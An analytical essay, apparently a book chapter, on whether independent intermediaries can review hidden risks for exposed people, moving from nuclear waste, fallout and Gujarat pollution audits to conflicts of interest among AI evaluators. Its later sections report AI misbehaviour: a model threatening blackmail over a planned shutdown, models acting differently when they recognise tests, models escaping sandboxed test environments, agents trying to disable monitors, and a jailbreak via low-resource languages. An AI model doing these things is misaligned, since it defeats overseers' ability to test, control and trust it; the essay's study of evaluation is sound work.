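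New Mexico had a more ambitious arrangement for reviewing the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a federal project, planned in the 1970s, to bury radioactive waste from weapons production in a salt bed more than 600 metres under the desert near Carlsbad. From 1978 the Department of Energy, which was building the plant, paid for a small team of scientists, the Environmental Evaluation Group, to review the project for the state. The group described itself as neither for nor against the plant. In 1988 Congress placed the group under New Mexico Tech, a state university.

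The group's scientists could follow the project for years, which few local residents could have done. They pressed the department to deepen a borehole near the planned waste rooms, and after the drillers struck pressurised brine in 1981, the department moved the rooms. The group also objected to the first waste container design, which had a single layer of containment, and the department eventually adopted a design with two.

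The plant opened in 1999, and the group closed in 2004 when the department stopped paying for it. In February 2014 a waste drum burst underground and contaminated about twenty workers with small amounts of radioactive material. Nobody can know whether the group would have prevented this, since workers had packed the drum incorrectly at Los Alamos, hundreds of kilometres away. But the department, which imposed the risk, had been able to end the review while it was still burying waste.

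Citizens' panels can disappear in a similar way. The Oregon Revised Statutes section *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* requires the commission that runs the Citizens' Initiative Review to decide before each general election whether it has enough money to carry out its duties. A well-chosen intermediary is of limited use to exposed people if someone else can let her job lapse.

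Many American states have a more permanent arrangement for people who buy electricity, gas or water. A state commission sets the prices, and a separate public office argues before it on the customers' behalf. In *Perilous Proxies*, Stein (2012) calls these offices "proxy advocates". They can put evidence on the commission's record, challenge its decisions and appeal, but they don't make the decisions. The commission has to consider the general interest, while an advocate takes the customers' side. A similar office could therefore argue Peter's case before a safety regulator.

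Stein also asks how independent such an advocate should be. He concludes that state advocates represent consumers best when free from political influence, while federal ones do better when they answer to consumers rather than to the public as a whole. He thinks an advocate can be so aloof that she loses touch with the people she represents. The federal evidence is thin, because the few federal advocates of the 1970s didn't last long. Nearly all customers also want lower bills, so an advocate can guess what they would tell her. She would have more trouble guessing how much extra risk a town's residents would accept in return for jobs.

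### The Committee for Nuclear Information

One group of scientists tried to avoid making that guess. In 1958 the biologist Barry Commoner and other residents of St. Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. Its scientists explained fallout in talks and a magazine, and the committee took no position on whether nuclear tests should continue. Commoner argued that scientists have no special authority to decide whether the bomb is worth the danger, so they should give citizens the facts and let them judge.

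The committee's best-known project measured strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body stores in bones and teeth. The committee asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth and had collected roughly 300,000 by 1970. In 1961 the physician Louise Reiss, who ran the project, published results in *Science* showing that strontium-90 levels had risen in the teeth of children born during the early 1950s. In 1963 her husband Eric, also a physician, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that fallout from the Nevada tests had exposed children who drank fresh local milk to dangerous amounts of radioactive iodine, a warning that parents in St. George had needed ten years earlier.

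Nobody elected the committee, but that mattered less because it didn't claim to decide for anyone. It wasn't entirely neutral. Commoner had worked on a petition against testing, and collecting children's teeth drew attention to the harm from fallout rather than to the military value of the bomb. Readers could allow for this because the committee showed them its evidence.

The committee also had no access to secret files, so it wasn't an intermediary in the sense used here. It had to reconstruct the danger from published figures and from traces in the bodies of exposed children. Outsiders can do this when a hazard leaves measurable traces, but it takes years, and by then some of the harm has usually happened. They can't do it for an AI model that a company hasn't released.

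### Exposed people beyond the border and in the future

Elections and local advisers don't help people exposed to a risk imposed by another country. The Bravo test of 1954 spread heavy fallout over inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a trustee under the United Nations, so the government imposing the risk was also the legal guardian of the people exposed to it. That April, a group of Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to have the tests stopped or, failing that, to have people moved to safety and taught how to protect themselves. The UN's Trusteeship Council asked for precautions but did not tell the United States to stop, and American tests in the islands continued until 1958.

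National AI safety institutes are in a similar position, except that they don't impose the risk. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department whose ministers answer to British voters. A model it tests may have users in nearly every country, and may endanger people who have never used it. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if a risk fell evenly on everyone, an institute that considered only British lives would ignore more than 99% of the expected deaths.

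Some institutes have an openly national mission. When the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it told the centre to represent American interests abroad, including by guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A person in Brazil could still benefit from the centre's tests, even though it doesn't represent her.

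How much this matters depends on the harm. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, British testers who want to protect Britain have nearly the same interest as everyone else, so Warren and Gastil's condition that interests match is more or less met. The condition is harder to meet when the harm depends on local conditions. In 2023, researchers at Brown University bypassed GPT-4's safeguards by translating forbidden requests into Zulu and other languages that its developers had probably tested less. An institute that serves an English-speaking public has less reason to look for that weakness.

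Governments have sometimes given foreigners a formal role. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that may cause serious environmental harm across a border must give the public in the affected areas the same opportunity to take part in assessing it as its own public. This would give Peter a hearing even if the border ran between his house and the plant. But the convention lets countries withhold information to protect national security or trade secrets, so it is weakest where an intermediary would be most useful. A natural extension would let the affected country nominate its own expert, cleared to see that information.

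People who aren't born yet can't nominate an intermediary. American rules require the Carlsbad plant to contain its waste for 10,000 years, so nearly everyone the Environmental Evaluation Group was trying to protect will live long after its members. In Wales, a 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. The commissioner can recommend changes but can't veto decisions, and future generations can't say when the commissioner is wrong.

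She can still act for them where their interests are fairly clear. People in 500 years will not want radioactive water. But if a government asked her whether they would accept a small risk of disaster in return for much greater wealth, she would have no way of finding out. An intermediary can therefore reasonably claim to protect future people, but has very little basis for consenting to risks on their behalf.

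### Whom people want to test AI

Surveys give some indication of which intermediaries people would choose. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed about 3,000 American adults and found that most wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Fewer wanted the government to do it, and fewer still the companies themselves. In a survey of about 3,500 British residents, published the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, large majorities wanted government or independent regulators to oversee AI safety rather than private companies alone. Even more thought it important that the authorities be able to stop the use of a dangerous product.

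These results count against leaving the job to the companies, but they don't give any particular tester authority, because a person who says she wants independent experts hasn't said who should appoint them. The engineer the company prefers, whose estimate was 1 in 50,000, is also an expert and may have no financial tie to the plant beyond this job.

Whoever appoints the tester usually also decides what she tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The audits compare how a tool treats applicants of different sexes, races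 and ethnicities. They needn't cover age or disability, so a deaf applicant whom the tool marks down for her speech in a recorded interview could read an honest audit and find nothing about that harm.

Exposed people could correct some of this even if they don't choose the tester. They could submit questions before she starts, and she could publish the questions and mark which ones she investigated. A deaf applicant, for example, could ask, without seeing the tool's code, whether anyone has tried it on deaf people.

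## Independence and capture

Premise 3 of the stand-in argument is that the intermediary is independent of the risk-imposer. An overseer can start out independent and lose that independence later. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to increasingly adopt the railways' point of view as it got older.

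Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have quoted this letter for decades as proof that the railways controlled the commission, although it shows only that one interested lawyer expected them to. They define *capture* as the process by which an industry, intentionally and through its own actions, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest was, in terms others can dispute, and show both that policy moved away from it and that the industry did something that plausibly caused much of the movement. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in the statutes a legislature has passed.

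Few accusations of capture meet this standard. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call the weakness of the evidence an open secret among scholars.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new system. The capture of an intermediary for exposed people can easily become strong. If Peter, who lives next to the chemical plant, stops fighting it because a captured inspector has reassured him, he may be worse off than if nobody had inspected it.

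### Telling capture from other failures

Suppose an inspector puts the yearly risk of death from a leak at 1 in 50,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000. The owners may have captured her, but the error could also have an innocent explanation.

She may have made an honest mistake. It takes a long series of reports to tell, because honest mistakes should sometimes make the plant look more dangerous than it is. If her errors nearly always favour the owners, carelessness is a poor explanation.

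The auditor may have had too little money or time. A two-day visit, for example, might not have reached the storage tanks. A bigger budget would fix this, but if the owners set the budget and want a lenient report, paying for only two days may be the cheapest way to get one.

An inspector may honestly agree with a plant's owners that tired operators follow the manual. Her agreement is not evidence of capture, and an inspector who never agreed with the owners would be useless. The test is whether she would have reached the same conclusion about a plant whose owners had no influence over her.

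Premise 3 requires more than the absence of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. An inspector who has had lunch with the plant's managers for ten years may come to see the risk as they do, although nobody planned this. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent, so she isn't captured under it, but Peter still can't treat her as independent.

### Five ways to lose independence

Payment is the most obvious. An auditor who cares only about money will gain from a false favourable report if

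*V* × *d* > *F* × *c*

where *V* is the value of the client's future business, *d* is how much more likely the client is to leave after an honest report, *F* is what the auditor loses if someone catches her, and *c* is the chance of that. If the business is worth $100,000, honesty raises the chance of losing it by half, and there is a 5% chance of a $200,000 loss for lying, the lie gains her $50,000 and costs her $10,000 on average. Real auditors also have consciences and reputations, but an honest one who keeps losing clients will eventually leave the trade.

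Selection can bias the result even if every candidate is honest, as with the five engineers who gave different estimates for Joan and Peter's plant. Selection also makes payment more dangerous, because *d* is large only if the client can replace the auditor.

The prospect of a future job can influence people whom the risk-imposer has never paid. A regulator on a government salary may hope to work in the industry later, and companies are more likely to hire her if they found her reasonable as a regulator.

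An intermediary may also depend on continued access. If she can see the evidence only as long as the risk-imposer allows it, *V* includes every future investigation, so even a nonprofit that refuses all payment can have a lot to lose.

The last mechanism is a shared outlook. Overseers who work with an industry every day pick up its vocabulary and its assumptions about what is normal. Carpenter and Moss call this *cultural capture* and admit that it is hard to prove.

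### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment and selection comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules contain sensible safeguards. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

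The audit reports were widely distrusted. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in a sample of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. For 2009 and 2010, they put a randomly chosen half under new rules, which had four parts.

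1. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and each factory had to accept the one it got.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

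Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

The old system was as bad as people thought. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. Honest errors wouldn't have clustered in that band, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were making numbers up. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

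The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

The factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings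 were genuine. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories, so factories had good reason to fear an accurate report.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the pay change helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat visits, for example, would achieve little if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

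The Gujarat study suggests that rules on auditors may not be enough to keep an intermediary honest. Under the old rules, auditors had to be certified, could stay with a client only for a limited time, and could lose their certificate, yet nearly a third of readings were still false. Gujarat also had the large advantage that a second team could take the same measurement at the same chimney ten days later. A biased auditor is much harder to catch where nobody can repeat the measurement.

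### The Academy's radiation study of 1956

In 1955, as public worry about fallout grew, the US National Academy of Sciences began a study of the biological effects of radiation. On paper, the Academy was a nearly ideal intermediary for the people downwind. It was a private body of eminent scientists, and the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, paid for the study, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) neither chose nor paid it.

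In *A Dispassionate and Objective Effort* (2007), the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin found that the study owed much of its influence to its reputation for detachment, but that it was the product of careful negotiation between the Academy's scientists, the AEC and Britain's Medical Research Council, which was preparing its own report. The two reports came out on the same day in June 1956. Hamblin also describes the agreement among the American scientists as fragile, and says that some participants later became disaffected.

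Access and outlook may explain more here than money and selection, which explain little. The AEC held much of the data and supported a great deal of American radiation research, so a committee of experts was bound to include people who depended on it. Two members of the genetics committee worked at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory. The chairman of the pathology committee, Shields Warren, had been the first head of the AEC's biology division. Another geneticist on the study, Hermann Muller, had reason to know the consequences of annoying the agency, because in 1955 it had kept him from presenting a paper at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

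But the geneticists concluded in the report that any dose of radiation to the reproductive organs, however small, does some genetic harm, which was much less comforting than the AEC's own statements. They also estimated that if tests continued at the recent rate, fallout would give the average American about 0.1 roentgen over thirty years, compared with about 3 from medical X-rays. That comparison was useful to the AEC, but like Strauss's reassurance in 1955, it relied on a national average, which was of little use to people living where fallout was heavy.

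By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is incomplete. Hamblin documents that the AEC took part in the negotiations, but it is difficult to show that the scientists would have reached different conclusions without its involvement. They may have agreed with the AEC that fallout was a small part of the average dose, which was probably true. But a family in St. George needed a local figure, and nobody at the negotiations was there to ask for one.

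### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic compares the evaluators it is placing inside the company to bank examiners, some of whom have offices in the largest banks. The comparison is fair but not entirely encouraging.

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of these banks, asked David Beim to find out what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim, a business professor and former banker, spent the summer working with eight of its senior officials. Their report was confidential, and the public saw it only because the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis obtained it by subpoena and put it online.

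Beim's team found that staff deferred too much to their superiors and that the whole organisation deferred too much to the banks. According to CU Times (2014), supervisors based in the banks' offices often lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, and examiners were demoralised when their managers didn't back them up against banks' complaints. According to Bloomberg News, the report also found that in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought they would achieve more by avoiding confrontation.

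Beim explained this behaviour to a Senate committee five years later. In Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, he was careful to say that his team had found no evidence of officials putting the banks' interests ahead of the public's. What they found was timidity, which he called the "weak form" of capture. (Carpenter and Moss use "weak" differently. Lax enforcement is closer to what they call *corrosive* capture, except that they would want proof that the banks had brought it about.)

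Beim gave two reasons for the timidity. One was that, he believed, all bright regulators in mid-career hope to some extent for an offer from a bank, which would pay much better. He mentioned Mike Silva, who led the supervision of Goldman Sachs. In secretly recorded conversations, Silva told colleagues that he would press the bank hard, but in Beim's view he then behaved very timidly. In 2013 Silva left for GE Capital, a finance company. Beim considered him able and conscientious, but thought the possibility of such a job had probably crossed his mind.

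The other reason was that regulators need bankers to explain things. Around 1980, Beim was building a swaps business at Bankers Trust. Swaps were then a new type of financial contract, and officials from the New York Fed came to ask him what they were. He explained for several hours, but they left with only an elementary understanding. He said that a regulator can demand documents, but a bank that feels under attack will hand over only the facts.

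Some of this is conjecture. Beim knew many of the people involved, but nobody can observe what a supervisor hopes for, and his team did not compare examiners who worked inside banks with those who visited. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn on a fixed timetable. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study found no support for the idea that officials were lenient because they wanted future jobs. The states' leniency seemed to reflect concern for the local economy and thinner resources.

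Officials sometimes abuse their connections to the industry they regulate. According to *Senate Hearing 113-570*, a U.S. senator complained in 2014 about an examiner who had left the New York Fed for Goldman Sachs and then received confidential information from a former colleague. Beim wanted Congress to bar all regulators, for three years after leaving government, from working in the industry they had regulated. The existing restrictions generally lasted one year and had many loopholes.

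### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI evaluators face most of these pressures at once. The companies they evaluate choose them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as four outside assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team and decide which employees the team may interview. Factories in Gujarat could also pick their audit firms, but Duflo and colleagues don't mention factories picking the individual inspectors.

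Payment is a problem mainly at Anthropic, which pays directly for the work of its first embedded evaluators. They come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent and there was no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation (CNBC, 2026). It said that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments.

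The fee probably matters less than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies had formed a group to sell its Claude models to large firms, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use them. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would damage a product that their colleagues sell. The evaluators may well be honest anyway, and they may rarely meet Accenture's consultants. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, neither company's press release about the evaluation acknowledged the possible conflict of interest.

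Goodfire has a milder version of this conflict. It will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor training and correct bad behaviour in models, so it has some interest in finding that the models became safer.

METR takes no payment, so it is freer from this kind of pressure. But *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that METR uses the companies' free access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and METR said in an earlier report that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It lists most of its past evaluations as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need the developers' permission. METR therefore depends on American companies largely because of secrecy, and an intermediary for secret evidence can't avoid that dependence by refusing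 money.

METR also discloses conditions in which a shared outlook could develop. It works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field is a few dozen organisations. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it recently raised commitments of about $71 million, which should make it harder for any single donor or company to threaten it.

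Some company employees may hesitate to help evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, two of whom believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of them wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This fear could hinder evaluators who learn mostly by talking to staff more than pressure on the evaluators themselves would.

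### The rules on conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets out five conditions. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed it. Several signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce, run or work for evaluators, so they have a professional interest in the outcome.

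| What the letter asks for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and pay it nothing that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control and discloses conflicts | Accenture has a large separate business with Anthropic. METR takes no fees but receives free access |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree with each other and with the company | OpenAI has named four. Anthropic announced only Accenture in September, while it was in talks with METR and other nonprofits |
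| Openness about methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the board, and only limited, temporary cuts to published reports | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve an evaluation that METR (2026) published in June |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Anthropic says there is no settled funding system |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work | Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's assessors get considerably less |

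Accenture seems to fail the first condition outright, because a partnership involving 30,000 employees seems significant. The letter is weaker on how evaluators are selected. It asks companies to "rely on" independent evaluators, which leaves the companies to choose them, and several evaluators chosen by one company may share whatever quality it was looking for. The letter also has no rule about evaluators later taking jobs at the companies.

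The rules already in force are mostly voluntary, and evaluators wrote many of them for themselves. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project requires against the risk of bias. Several evaluators follow AEF-1, a standard that includes questions about conflicts and working conditions. The companies have been less specific. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways of designing tests that give valid results, but an evaluator with a stake in the answer can still produce a valid test. In September several companies signed a White House accord promising to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators told NPR that they and the companies still had no common standards for dealing with each other.

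California passed two laws in 2026 on independent verification organisations, including one that creates a register of AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would have the federal government license such organisations. Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, argues that without official oversight the evaluators would come to depend on the companies for revenue and start approving whatever they saw. That is a reasonable concern, but licensing alone wouldn't prevent this. In Gujarat's old system, the regulator certified every auditor, and factories still shopped around for lenient ones.

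### Whether experts have to be insiders

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that evaluators can't gain expertise without becoming close to the people they review. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before turning to AI, told NPR that anyone with the right skills has probably crossed paths with those people. Beim's afternoon explaining swaps supports this, since the officials couldn't have learned about them without a banker's help. An independent evaluator who doesn't understand the evidence can't help the people exposed to the risk.

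The reply is right about knowledge but doesn't justify every kind of closeness. An evaluator may need to have worked at an AI company, but she doesn't need to be hoping for another job there, and her employer doesn't need to sell the company's products. Former employees can also be severe critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told NPR that AI companies have "all the bargaining power" over evaluators.

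The Gujarat case is probably the best answer to the reply. The same audit firms, with the same skills, reported more honestly when the factory could neither choose nor pay them, so independence there did not reduce expertise. But those auditors needed little from the factory beyond access to a chimney and a drain. An AI evaluator also needs the developer's engineers to explain what she is looking at, and they may help her less if they see her as an opponent.

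Public bodies could reduce the problem by training their own experts. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and financial reporting. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were serious, the information was sensitive and safety claims were expensive to check. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. But they didn't measure whether any of the systems worked well, and the New York Fed had plenty of trained staff when Beim's team found it too deferential.

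A more promising arrangement would separate the people who need the company's cooperation from the people who check them. Embedded evaluators could work closely with engineers, while a second team with no relationship to the company repeated a random sample of their tests. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did roughly this. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could, for example, have a company hide a known flaw in a test version of a model. An evaluator who found the flaw and kept quiet would be fairly easy to identify, although one who missed it might just be incompetent.

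### Remedies with evidence behind them

The strongest evidence is for Gujarat's whole package of random assignment, payment from a central fund, repeat checks and pay for accuracy. It comes from only one industry in one Indian state, but from a randomised experiment that measured the effects on pollution itself. The package might be more practical for AI than it sounds. A few dozen evaluators may be enough for random assignment, since only 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year and 34 in the second. The harder problem is specialisation, because an expert on biological weapons can't take over a test of hacking ability.

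Weaker evidence supports changing who pays and rotating individual auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before. This is only a correlation, because the factories that paid may have differed in other ways, but it is consistent with the experiment. There is less evidence for a ban on later employment, and such a ban might deter able people from becoming evaluators in a field that is short of them.

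AI evaluators now rely most on disclosing conflicts of interest, a safeguard with some of the least encouraging evidence behind it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the volunteers didn't discount their advice enough to compensate. Evaluators who care about their reputations may behave better than advisers in a laboratory experiment. But a reader who learns that some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies still can't tell how far to adjust METR's conclusions.

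## What the intermediary must be able to verify

An evaluator with no ties to the risk-imposer can still reach the wrong answer, because most of what she knows comes from the organisation she is checking. Premise 4 of the stand-in argument is that the intermediary can find out the relevant facts. At Joan and Peter's plant, an inspector would have to answer at least six questions. Are the maintenance records genuine, and has she seen all of them? Is the valve she tests the same kind as the valves on the tanks, and is her test relevant to leaks? Does the alarm work on an ordinary night, and has anyone changed anything since her visit? She needs a different kind of access to answer each question, and without it she can work carefully and honestly and still reassure people wrongly.

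### Genuine and complete evidence

In Gujarat, a second team could catch invented readings by measuring the same chimney again. Someone who reviews secret evidence also needs the original data instead of a summary, and the means to repeat some of the measurements. For an AI model, that means full transcripts of the tests and enough computing power to rerun them. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can check whether it is consistent but not whether the tests happened.

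A company may vouch for a claim instead of letting the intermediary verify it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes such an arrangement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can confirm the information independently or if OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement that the information is true. An attestation lets people hold OpenAI responsible if the claim turns out to be false, but it doesn't help Apollo check whether the claim is true.

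Completeness is harder to check, because every record an inspector sees may be genuine. Suppose the plant's leak alarm fails half the time, and the owners test it four times and show her one successful test. The chance that they have at least one success to show her is

1 − (1/2)^4 ≈ 94%

so she will nearly always see proof of a working alarm. To catch this, she needs a list of all the tests, preferably one that somebody wrote before the results came in. Failing that, she needs the freedom to look through the files and talk to the people who ran the tests. An outsider with that freedom in 1953 could have heard the doubts about the sheep that the AEC left out of its public report.

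METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what such access can achieve. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, interviewed employees, and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which nobody could have discovered from that report alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

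### The right system

In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. That version came second, but Meta had tuned it for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. A safety test could mislead in the same way if the version tested differs from the one released.

An evaluator can partly check that the model she tested is the one in use, without learning anything about its design, by comparing hashes. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. If the two hashes match, the models are almost certainly the same. She still has to know that the company calculated the second hash from the file its computers are running, so she or someone she trusts needs access to those computers.

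The same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on its instructions, the tools it can use and the filters around it. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, often with fewer restrictions than any customer would get. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outsiders have mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces, which roughly means typing in questions and reading the answers. Testers working this way can't see how the company's own staff use the model or what they allow it to do.

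### The right test

A test can be genuine, complete and performed on the right system and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Anthropic discussed construct validity in a research post in November 2026, and Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives one of the company's examples. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well on a test that counts refusals, but it will also turn away a person in crisis without directing her to anyone who could help. Another common test consists of a single question, but people usually get harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Scores can also change when the tester switches from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

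An evaluator who receives only a score can't detect any of this. She needs to see the questions, the answers and the marking rules, and to review them with an expert on the harm in question. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures, because an auditor who can only confirm the company's chosen numbers will miss whatever the company didn't think to measure.

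A bad test can also make a model look worse than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave AI models access to a fictional man's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Most news coverage didn't stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly to get it. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said they closed off the model's other options one by one. That July, the UK AI Security Institute complained that many such experiments relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers in the field reply that extreme cases show what a model can do, which is a fair defence as long as nobody mistakes the result for an estimate of how often it will happen.

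Even a well-designed test may not predict what happens elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, mentions a randomised trial by METR in which programmers unexpectedly took longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, a result that testing the tools alone could not have shown.

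Some systems behave differently during a test. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions during ordinary driving. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody designed them to. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* quotes Apollo's view that this recognition "reduces the trust we can have in our evaluations". An evaluator can examine ordinary use as well as tests, as the university did, but only if the company lets her see records of that use.

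### Working safeguards and later changes

The best evidence that a safeguard works comes from attacking it or watching it in ordinary use. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models got from cybersecurity test environments onto the open internet, and then into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had intended to seal those environments, so if an auditor had only asked staff how they worked, the staff might well have said there was no internet connection. An auditor with permission to try to get out could have found the connection.

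In October 2026, OpenAI described how it tests the systems that monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the company used recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. This method is sensible, but people who build a monitor tend to think of the attacks they built it to stop, so an outside evaluator should be able to invent some of the incidents without warning them. Similarly, the plant inspector could arrive unannounced at one in the morning to count the operators.

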